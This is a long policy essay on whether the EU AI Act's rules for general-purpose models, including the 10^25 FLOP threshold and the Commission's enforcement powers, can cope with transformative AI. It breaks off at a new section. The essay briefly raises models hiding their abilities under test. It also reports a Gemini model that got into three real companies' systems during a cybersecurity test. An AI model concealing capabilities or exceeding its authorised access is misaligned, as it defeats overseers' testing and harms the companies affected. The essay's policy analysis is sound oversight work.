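# Can the EU's Rules for General-Purpose AI Scale to Transformative Systems?

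## The EU rules for general-purpose AI and what "transformative" means

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), published in July 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, in *AI Act*, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI in the world. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. It grades these systems by the danger of their use, banning a few uses, allowing others on strict conditions and leaving many alone. A shorter chapter deals with general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products such as chatbots, whose makers cannot know in advance everything that customers will do with them. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), lists OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral as examples.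 According to the timeline, the Act regulates systems by their risks and models by their capabilities.

The Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the chapter on models through a department called the AI Office. It supervises only a few companies, and their models improve every few months. The chapter has therefore become a test case for a wider problem in AI policy, whether a government can write rules for present models that will still work once AI is powerful enough to remake the economy. Researchers usually call such AI "transformative".

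### Transformative AI, AGI and frontier models

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written in 2016 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That is a very high bar, because income per person hardly grew for most of recorded history, but after the industrial revolution it grew for generations, and most people in the industrialising countries left the land. His more concrete cases include AI that can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing the technology behind such a transition, and AI that can perform the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016, unaided and at a similar cost.

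His general definition is based on effects, which is awkward for lawmakers because a rule against harm has to apply beforehand, and nobody can confirm a revolution until it is well under way. A version based on ability is more useful for regulation. It defines transformative AI as AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by automating most research or most work.

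Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone found that researchers were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they separated three levels, all involving change that society could not in practice reverse. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI changes most of the important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI brings change comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so Karnofsky's definition corresponds to their highest level.

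Whether AI's impact is closer to that of electricity or the industrial revolution matters for the EU's rules. Governments regulated electricity by fairly ordinary means, such as wiring standards, inspectors and licences for suppliers. If AI's impact is similar to electricity's, the EU's approach has good precedents. AI that does most of the research would be harder to regulate, because the technology could then change faster than any committee can write a standard for it.

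Transformative AI is easily confused with artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it refers to the effect a system can have on a society, while AGI refers to the system itself. AGI usually means a system that matches or beats people across nearly all intellectual work; OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that did only chemistry and materials research might transform an economy without being general, while an AGI that cost more to run than a human staff might change little for years.

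"Frontier model", by contrast, is a relative term. For its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Some model is always at the frontier, so the term does not indicate how capable a model is in absolute terms.

The EU's legislators used other words, and none of the three terms is among the sixty-eight definitions in *Article 3*, the glossary in the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

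### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition applies regardless of how the company offers the model. It mentions large-scale self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting missing pieces of its data without human labels, as a typical training method but does not require it. It excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

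The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, cites the recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles of an EU law, to indicate how large a general-purpose model is. According to one recital, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data with self-supervision. A model that works only with text or only with images can also qualify if the medium is flexible enough.

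The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the model in the EU in the course of business, whether free of charge or for payment. Article 2, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in its *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers outside the EU on the same terms as those inside it. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *General-purpose AI models*. A business that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines.

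The Act classes some general-purpose models as having systemic risk. It defines this risk in terms of high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be specific to such capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission gives two examples in its questions and answers: models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and unintended loss of control over models that act autonomously.

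Under Article 51, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a model can enter this class through a technical assessment of its capabilities or a Commission decision that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission may make that decision on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, and it considers factors such as the number of users and the model's access to tools. In practice, classification depends largely on a compute threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer carries out. In March 2025 the European Commission, relying on the research group Epoch AI, estimated that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing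 the threshold or learning that it will cross it, which can be well before training ends. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which lets it amend specified details of a law without reopening the whole law.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. A transformative general-purpose model would almost certainly meet the definition on the day of its release, without any amendment to the Act. But because the definition sets no absolute level of ability, the best chatbot of 2024 and a model that could automate most research belong to the same legal class, with the same list of duties.

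### What providers must do

The basic duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. As *Article 53* in the European Commission's edition sets them out, a provider must:

1. write technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, keep it current, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
2. give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
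3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the means to detect when a rights holder has opted out of text and data mining;
4. publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties in points 1 and 2 if they publish the parameters, the architecture and information on use. They lose that exemption if the model carries systemic risk. The Commission's reason is that a provider may find it hard to apply safeguards once anyone can download the model, so it may have to assess and reduce the risks before release.

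Providers of models with systemic risk have the basic duties and several more under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, according to the wording that the compliance firm Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, whether they arise from the model's development, release or use. They must track, document and report serious incidents, which the European Commission's glossary describes as events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. They must also protect the model and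 the hardware it runs on against attack.

The basic duties require a provider to write documentation and pass it on. Article 55 goes further by requiring a provider to find out what its model might do and act on the findings. Any hope that the Act can handle transformative AI rests almost wholly on this article. It is broad and names no particular technology or danger, which should help it last. But it sets no level of risk at which a provider must stop, and no provider needs the Commission's permission to release a model. The protection it gives depends on what "assess and mitigate" comes to mean in practice.

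Two kinds of document fill in that meaning. The first is the Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers and, as the European Commission notes, a chapter on safety and security for the few with the most advanced models. Following the Code gives no legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission can take a provider's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. The second is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Following one gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance, but none exists yet for general-purpose models. A provider that uses neither document must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

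### What the Commission can do to a provider

The European Commission's edition of the Act sets out its powers over these providers in four articles.

1. **Information.** Under *Article 91* the Commission may demand the documentation that a provider has drawn up, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. **Evaluation and access.** Under *Article 92* the AI Office may test a model itself, after consulting the board of member-state representatives. It may do so where the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or in order to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint outside experts and can ask for access through an API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another) or by other means, source code included.
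3. **Corrective measures.** Under *Article 93* the Commission may request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the provider offers its own remedies for a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
4. **Fines.** Under *Article 101* the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Grounds include breaking the rules, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a measure requested under Article 93.

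The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and the ceiling is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The maximum fine for prohibited practices, such as social scoring, is 7% or €35 million, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. Some press reports wrongly apply that 7% to general-purpose AI. A provider can contest a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

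A provider that fails to comply with a request under Article 93 risks a fine. More importantly, the Commission may request mitigation measures only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The AI Office must therefore be able to test a very capable model, or find someone who can, before it can require a company to make that model safer. Article 92 does not mention evaluation before release or make release wait for an evaluation, although a summary in Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), a news report in The Next Web, states that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

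The European Commission plans to begin enforcement with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a provider discuss the provider's practices. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps its stronger, formal powers for cases in which talking is not enough.

### When the rules apply

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025 for models released from that date. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026.

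The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, although some readers have taken the delay to mean that the whole Act is on hold.

### The question

A regime scales if it can be adapted to stay effective as AI grows more capable, without being replaced by a different kind of regime. The Act allows some adaptation. The Commission can change the compute threshold and the lists of what documentation must contain by delegated act, and the AI Office can encourage a revision of the Code. Other parts can change only if the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, amend the Act. These include the definition of a general-purpose model, the link between a provider's duties and the market, and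 the ceiling on fines.

A law can also fail while it remains in force. Providers might keep filing their documents and the Commission might keep reading them, while the dangerous systems, or the dangerous uses of them, fall outside the rules. The question is therefore whether the EU's present duties and powers, adjusted by the means the Act allows, can still be effective in finding and reducing the most serious risks when systems are much more capable than those its drafters had in mind, up to and including transformative AI.

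## The argument that today's rules can grow with the technology

People who argue about whether the AI Act can keep up with AI are often arguing about different things. Some are concerned with scope, which is the range of models the rules cover. A dangerous system could fall outside the definitions, for instance because its maker never puts it on the market. Others are concerned with content, because rules that cover the right models can still require too little of their makers. There are also questions of capacity, which is the regulator's ability to judge what a company tells it and act on that judgement, and of timing, which is whether the regulator acts before the harm occurs.

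A regime can do well on one of these and badly on another. The Act's scope partly adjusts as models improve, because its standard for high-impact capabilities is relative. It has no comparable mechanism for adding duties, training evaluators or speeding up decisions. Timing may be the hardest to get right for very capable AI, since fines and recalls come after release and some harms are permanent. *The EU AI Act*, a 2024 article from the Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of a stolen model. Thieves could remove its safeguards, and no authority could get it back.

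### Five premises

The Commission and the Act's supporters have made parts of their case in speeches, interviews and articles. Together, the parts form a single argument with five premises.

1. **Future systems will descend from today's models and come from identifiable providers.** If so, the AI Office already knows the companies that will build transformative AI. The premise would gain support if one of those companies released a general-purpose model that could automate most research. It would suffer if such a system came out of a defence programme, because the Act does not apply to military and national security uses, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). A system that its maker kept for internal use would also count against it.
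2. **The law leaves detail to instruments that officials can update.** The chief example is the Code of Practice, which fills in Article 55. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls the Code a way of updating expectations without reopening the law. A revision that dealt with a new capability within months of its appearance would bear this out. Revisions that arrived a generation of models too late would refute it, and so would a danger that only the Parliament and the Council had the power to address.
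3. **Monitoring gives early warning.** Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that providers must keep assessing models after they enter the market, as Cakirtekin (2026) reports in *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*. The best confirmation would be a case in which an assessment or an incident report led the AI Office to demand a fix before anyone suffered serious harm. If regulators kept learning of dangerous behaviour only after the damage, or if models concealed their abilities under test, the premise would fail.
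4. **Expertise and legal powers built now carry over.** The EU wants more capacity to evaluate models, above all in cybersecurity, and aims to have it working by 2027, according to Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. Evidence for this premise would be an evaluation in which the AI Office found a risk that the provider had missed, followed by a corrective measure that survived in court. Evidence against it would be a new generation of models for which the staff's methods no longer worked, or to which they could not get access.
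5. **A regime begun later would start too late.** More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and its first powers to fine a provider. A legislature that works at this speed, and waits until AI is automating most research, will probably miss the transition. The premise would look weaker if some country passed an effective emergency law within weeks, or if the EU had to discard its early law and begin again.

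The argument requires all of its first four premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would give all four together only about a 41% chance. This calculation is crude, because the premises can be partly true and are probably somewhat correlated, but it shows how someone can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

The claim about starting late is a reason not to wait, but it is not evidence that the Act will scale. A person could accept it and still think that the EU had started with the wrong law. The Centre for Future Generations took a version of this position in 2024. It welcomed the general-purpose rules, warned that they might be out of date before they took effect, and urged the EU to amend them at once.

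### How the bill changed between 2021 and 2023

No one can yet observe how well the Act works for transformative AI. The closest thing to a test came while the Act was still a bill, when a new kind of AI emerged that did not fit the Commission's proposal.

The April 2021 proposal would have regulated all AI by its use, as the Act still does for finished systems. This works for a product with a specific purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so, as Gstrein and colleagues explain, it does not fit easily into any of the risk categories. Thousands of regulated products could have been built on a model whose maker had few duties of its own.

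According to Uuk, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, pointed out this gap together with others in a public consultation in August 2021. The Council's presidency rotates among the member states every six months. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, and in 2022 the French presidency proposed handling it separately from other AI systems. By late 2022 the governments had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some obligations.

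OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a negotiating position that included a dedicated, tiered set of rules for "foundation models", then a popular name for general-purpose models.

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text. The governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted the stricter proposals. They preferred self-regulation through codes of conduct because they feared heavy rules would hold back start-ups such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany (Defossez and Napier, 2026, *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*). The final session lasted 36 hours and ended on 8 December 2023. The compromise dropped the term "foundation model" but kept the idea of tiers, in the form now in the Act.

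### Foresight or a patch

Uuk thinks the EU's critics often tell an incomplete story of failure, in which ChatGPT blindsided the negotiators and proved that regulators are always one product behind. Outsiders had identified the gap fifteen months before ChatGPT, and the Council had begun to close it. On his account, ChatGPT made the problem politically impossible to ignore, and the institutions responded well. They extended the law from uses to models, set up an office to enforce the new rules, and deliberately left the details to a Code. He says the framework's success will still depend on implementation, institutional capacity and the political will to take difficult decisions.

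Uuk heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute and helped shape the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. The early warning he credits came partly from his own organisation. He therefore knows the process from the inside and has some reason to think well of its result. His chronology is easy to check against public documents, but his use of the word "adapted" is a judgement.

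Gstrein and colleagues describe the same events more critically. They write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators, and that the Parliament's text of June 2023 was the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. The articles on systemic risk gave them the impression that legislators had at some point stopped considering technical detail, written what officials needed to start investigating the largest models, and left the rest for later. Defossez and Napier are harsher still, arguing that the push to finish before the European elections left gaps and vague wording for the Commission to repair, and that pressure from the three governments weakened strong proposals.

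The two readings agree on most of the facts, and "patched under pressure" is a fair description of the last months. The final text is "diluted" compared with the Parliament's version, but France, Germany and Italy had asked for codes of conduct instead of direct regulation and did not get their way. Defossez and Napier write that the negotiators rejected direct regulation of foundation models. That is hard to reconcile with Articles 53 and 55, which place binding duties on the companies that make them. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, praised the EU for resisting lobbying.

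A more troubling feature of the episode, for anyone who hopes to see it repeated, is that warnings and diplomacy produced only a partial answer in the Council. The full response, the tiered regime, came after ChatGPT had become famous around the world. ChatGPT got politicians' attention fairly harmlessly, but with a more dangerous capability, the event that gets their attention might be the harm itself.

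### Adapting a bill and adapting a law

Even on Uuk's reading, the history is weak evidence of what will happen now that the Act is in force. Between 2021 and 2023 the negotiators could rewrite any clause, and no company had yet built its compliance around the old wording. Officials now have only the Code and delegated acts to work with, and the Commission needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council for any other change.

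The negotiators made the definition of AI harder to change. In the Commission's proposal, the definition depended on an annex, which the Commission could have altered fairly easily with the help of technical experts. The final Act puts the definition in its main text, so changing it requires the full legislative procedure. Gstrein and colleagues think this makes the law clearer and more democratic, but also less future-proof. The definition of a general-purpose model is also in the main text and is just as hard to change.

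The process was also slow, taking five years from the first warning to the first possible fine. Outsiders raised the problem in a consultation in August 2021. Political agreement took another 28 months, the duties began to apply 20 months after that, and the Commission had to wait 12 more months before it could enforce them. A revision of the Code could skip most of these stages, which is why so much of the case for scaling depends on the Code. A change that needed new legislation would have to go through most of them again, while companies replaced their models several times.

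The Parliament and the Council reopened the Act with the Digital Omnibus of 2026, which shows that they can do so within about two years of adopting it. But the Omnibus's best-known effect, the delay to the high-risk rules, followed complaints from industry that the law could impede innovation, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Since legislators can also weaken the law when they reopen it, an argument from adaptability needs some reason to expect that they will strengthen it.

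The drafting history contains one better piece of evidence for Uuk's side. In 2021, the warning about general-purpose AI came from outsiders answering a consultation, and nobody had to act on it. The Act has since created bodies whose job is to notice such problems, including a scientific panel whose 60 members must not have ties to AI providers. If a comparable gap opened today, there would at least be a body to report it to, which makes an early warning more likely. However, the panel can only advise, and legislators would still have to close any gap in the text of the law.

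### The Commission's confidence

The Commission holds that the Act needs no rewriting. Virkkunen argued in June 2026, as Axios reported, that the law is technology-neutral and so already covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. That claim became harder to defend in September, when Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend.

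In an interview with Reuters on 9 October, Virkkunen said Europe was "well equipped" to deal with the safety and security of very capable models (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The French version of the Reuters report, Foo's *La responsable européenne des technologies estime que l'Union est «bien armée»*, gives her reasons more fully. She said that the Act covers the whole life cycle of these models, and that regulators tell companies how to evaluate them and will listen to the scientific panel. She also rejected some companies' complaint that the rules were already out of date, saying that the legislators had anticipated later developments by providing for risk assessment, outside experts and continued monitoring.

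Most of Virkkunen's argument concerns scope and content, and she has a reasonable case on both. The duty to assess systemic risk does not depend on whether the model answers questions or acts on its own, and the Act's drafters had loss of control in mind. When she spoke, there was little evidence about capacity and timing. The Commission had held its enforcement powers for less than ten weeks. It had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, and she was still evaluating the replies. She is also the politician responsible for the law. The question in October concerned the agents of 2026, so a "yes" would not settle the question about transformative systems.

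Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, takes a position between the Commission and its critics. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes him saying that the Act correctly anticipated agents going rogue, but that the AI Office has nowhere near enough staff. He and three other members of the Parliament also warn of "legislative gaps", since the EU has shelved a plan for separate rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable for harm. Revising the Code could not fill that gap, because the Act never covered this kind of liability.

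### Why legal scholars doubt that the Act is future-proof

Defossez and Napier give the Act credit for its technology-neutral definitions, its reach beyond Europe, its central AI Office and its use of codes, which can change faster than legislation. They mainly object that the Act puts changing systems into fixed classes. They imagine a chatbot sold to answer simple customer questions and classed as minimal risk. Six months later it is flagging "problematic" customers, deciding whom to serve first and drawing on sensitive data. Its class still depends on the purpose for which the provider put it on the market, and nothing in the Act reclassifies it automatically.

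This is a serious criticism of the rules for AI systems. It is weaker against the chapter on general-purpose models, which Defossez and Napier treat more briefly. Under that chapter, a model's class depends on what it can do, regardless of the purpose its provider declared, and the Commission can move a model to a higher class on its own initiative.

Their other objections do apply to general-purpose models. The Act has no fast track for urgent enforcement. Its criteria for designating a model are loose enough to invite court challenges, which would cause further delay. And if the Commission has to keep amending thresholds after the technology has moved, it will always be catching up, which they call "regulatory firefighting". A supporter could answer that every update is a response to something, and that reacting is fine if it happens quickly enough. The dispute is then about whether the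 Commission can act in time, and neither side has much evidence because the Commission has had so little time to use its powers.

Gstrein and colleagues are more hopeful about the Act in general. They see it as a shift from reactive to proactive government of AI, but say its biggest uncertainty is probably whether it is future-proof. Like Defossez and Napier, they find the systemic-risk criteria too vague and the compute threshold too exact. Both complaints can be true, but their remedies conflict. An exact threshold makes it clear which companies are covered but goes out of date quickly, while a broad criterion lasts longer but is easier to dispute. The Act uses both, so officials can cover a risky model that falls below the threshold, but their right to do so is then open to challenge.

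They also see a political cost in the feature that supporters like most, which is that officials can update the rules. Officials are then making the decisions, and voters may object. Their example is the EU's phase-out of incandescent light bulbs between 2009 and 2013. Legislators set only broad guidelines and left the rest to the Commission, and people objected when they found that "the Commission" was taking away their bulbs. Rules for transformative AI would affect far more than lighting, but the AI Act has safeguards against a repeat. The Commission must report on how it uses its delegated powers, the powers may lapse after five years, and the Parliament or the Council can revoke them at any time. These are sensible democratic protections, but they also mean that the Act's flexibility lasts only as long as its political support.

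Gstrein and colleagues end by comparing the AI Act to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2016 privacy law, whose worldwide influence many in Brussels hope to repeat. Data protection law began in the 1970s and went through an EU directive in 1995, so its principles were settled long before the regulation. The AI Act has had no such preparation, and the technology it covers is changing much faster. A supporter might reply that the Act is itself the preparation, an early law from which the EU can learn to write a better one. That would be a good reason to have started in 2021, but it would also mean that the rules for transformative AI may have to be different.

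## Whether the definition and the compute threshold still pick out the right models

The compute threshold is a good test of the claim that officials can keep the Act current. It is more exposed to technical progress than most parts of the chapter on models, and the Commission can change it without a new law. If the Commission struggles to keep a single number up to date, there is less reason to trust the parts of the regime that need more judgement.

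### How a model enters the class and how it leaves

A provider can contest the presumption that comes with crossing 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, it may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The provider has to make this case itself, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

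The Commission has to justify including a model in the systemic-risk class if it falls below the threshold. Besides users and tools, the criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, input and output types, benchmark results and autonomy. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the scientific panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the class. Once six months have passed since the Commission designated a model, its provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and objective reasons.

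Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts when the thresholds need updating to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient (European Commission, *Article 51*). In its questions and answers, the Commission mentions that it could change the number or add further thresholds alongside it. A delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

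The Code of Practice is the instrument that supporters of the Act rely on most for quick updates. It can change what providers of the most advanced models must do, but not which models fall into that category, because the European Commission lists the classification thresholds among the subjects that the Code should not address.

### Whether the Commission has changed the threshold

The Commission had apparently not changed the threshold by December 2026. Its edition of the Act, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25. There is no sign of a delegated act since then, and one adopted in the autumn would normally still have been open to objections in December.

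Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, published in July by the regulatory news service MLex, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September on updating the threshold.

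In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed the review among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on MLex's account. The note "de-prioritised" the criteria for systemic risk, but it was unclear whether that ruled out work on them in 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

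This delay is early evidence against an argument that depends on quick updates. It is partly excusable because the threshold covers some models it should leave out and misses others it should cover, and raising or lowering it to correct one error makes the other worse.

### Too many models above the threshold

When the negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, very few models had used that much computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, took about 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown by four to five times a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 would put the largest training run of 2026 at about 130 to 250 times the threshold.

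As the frontier advances, ordinary models also exceed the compute threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed to be above 10^25 FLOP. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025) forecast, with 90% confidence, between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. They also expect the number of new models above the threshold to rise every year.

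These figures are rough because companies now seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders infer it from hardware, cost and performance. The growth rate may not last. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because OpenAI put more effort into later stages of training. The counts are also worldwide, so they may include models that never reach the EU market. Even so, the low end of Kumar and Manning's range is about three times the 2025 count.

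Whether the threshold should cover the extra models depends on what the class is for. The European Commission wants the threshold to "single out the most advanced models", and it is too far below the frontier to do that. The extra models are less of a problem if the main aim is to identify models that could help a terrorist, because a model that could do so in 2023 can still do so today.

### Too few models above the threshold

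Developers also learn to get more out of the same computation. If this efficiency improves threefold every year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026, a twenty-seventh as much. A company could then reproduce the capability that worried the negotiators and stay far below their threshold.

The rate of three times a year is close to the central estimate of Anson Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, which makes a large difference after three years:

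| Time for the required computation to halve | Improvement per year | Needed in 2026 for what took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| about 7.6 months | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

Even at the slowest rate, reaching the old capability would take only about a sixth of the threshold compute. A bigger doubt is whether the rates apply to dangerous abilities. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and a model could improve at that without getting better at planning a cyberattack. They also left out later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason at length, where developers have since made large gains.

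A model close to the state of the art was probably trained with less compute than the threshold, and it appeared more than six months before providers' duties began to apply. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. R1 was built on V3, which DeepSeek reported used 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, a third of the threshold. The extra training for R1 probably did not bring the total above the threshold.

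Together, the two trends explain why raising the threshold, as France and Germany wanted, is risky. If training efficiency triples each year, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 achieves roughly what 2.7 × 10^26 would have in 2023, more than ten times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. A threshold of 10^26 would shorten the AI Office's list, but it would also remove the presumption from models considerably more capable than those the negotiators wrote it for.

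### What training compute leaves out

Wherever the compute threshold is set, it covers only computation done before release. One of the Act's recitals counts computation used to enhance the model "prior to deployment", including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but not computation used when the model answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, and OpenAI reported in 2024 that o1's accuracy in mathematics rose as it got more time to think. A provider can let a model think for longer, or have it make a thousand attempts and keep the best, without using any more training compute.

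This gap could become serious for transformative AI, because how much research AI can automate depends partly on how many copies of a model a company can run and for how long. Two companies could train identical models, which would fall on the same side of the compute threshold, but the company with a hundred times as many chips to run its model on might have a far greater effect on science.

Another difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The recital covers the compute used to generate those answers but does not mention the compute used to train the larger model, which is usually much greater. Fine-tuning can also add a dangerous skill to an existing model with a small fraction of the compute used to train it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more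 than a third of the original training compute.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, expect these techniques and specialised small models to make training compute a poor proxy for risk, and they ask the AI Office to reconsider using it. They wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE with support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, and large technology companies have an obvious interest in how the EU sets the threshold. But the technical argument is sound, and people who want stricter rules also make it.

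They also argue that AI agents do not fit neatly into the Act's categories, because much of the risk depends on how someone deploys the agent. An agent usually consists of a model and software that gives it tools, a memory and a way to act repeatedly. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 policy and technical documents, screened 896 academic papers, and found no clear and consistent boundary between a model and a system. They suggest that a model should mean the trained parameters and their architecture, with everything else belonging to the system. This definition is sensible, but the law measures the model's computation, so the measure would exclude the software that turns a chatbot into an agent.

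The Commission can deal with some of this by designation. It accepts that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk through its reach or through such software. But before it had enforcement powers, it described its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and said that the AI Office was seeking outside help to evaluate their safety. Virkkunen's claim in June 2026 that the Act already covers agents is stronger, but both statements can be accurate, because a law can apply to agents before its regulator knows what to require of them.

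### A biological model outside the definition

The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a specialised model can be dangerous and still not qualify.

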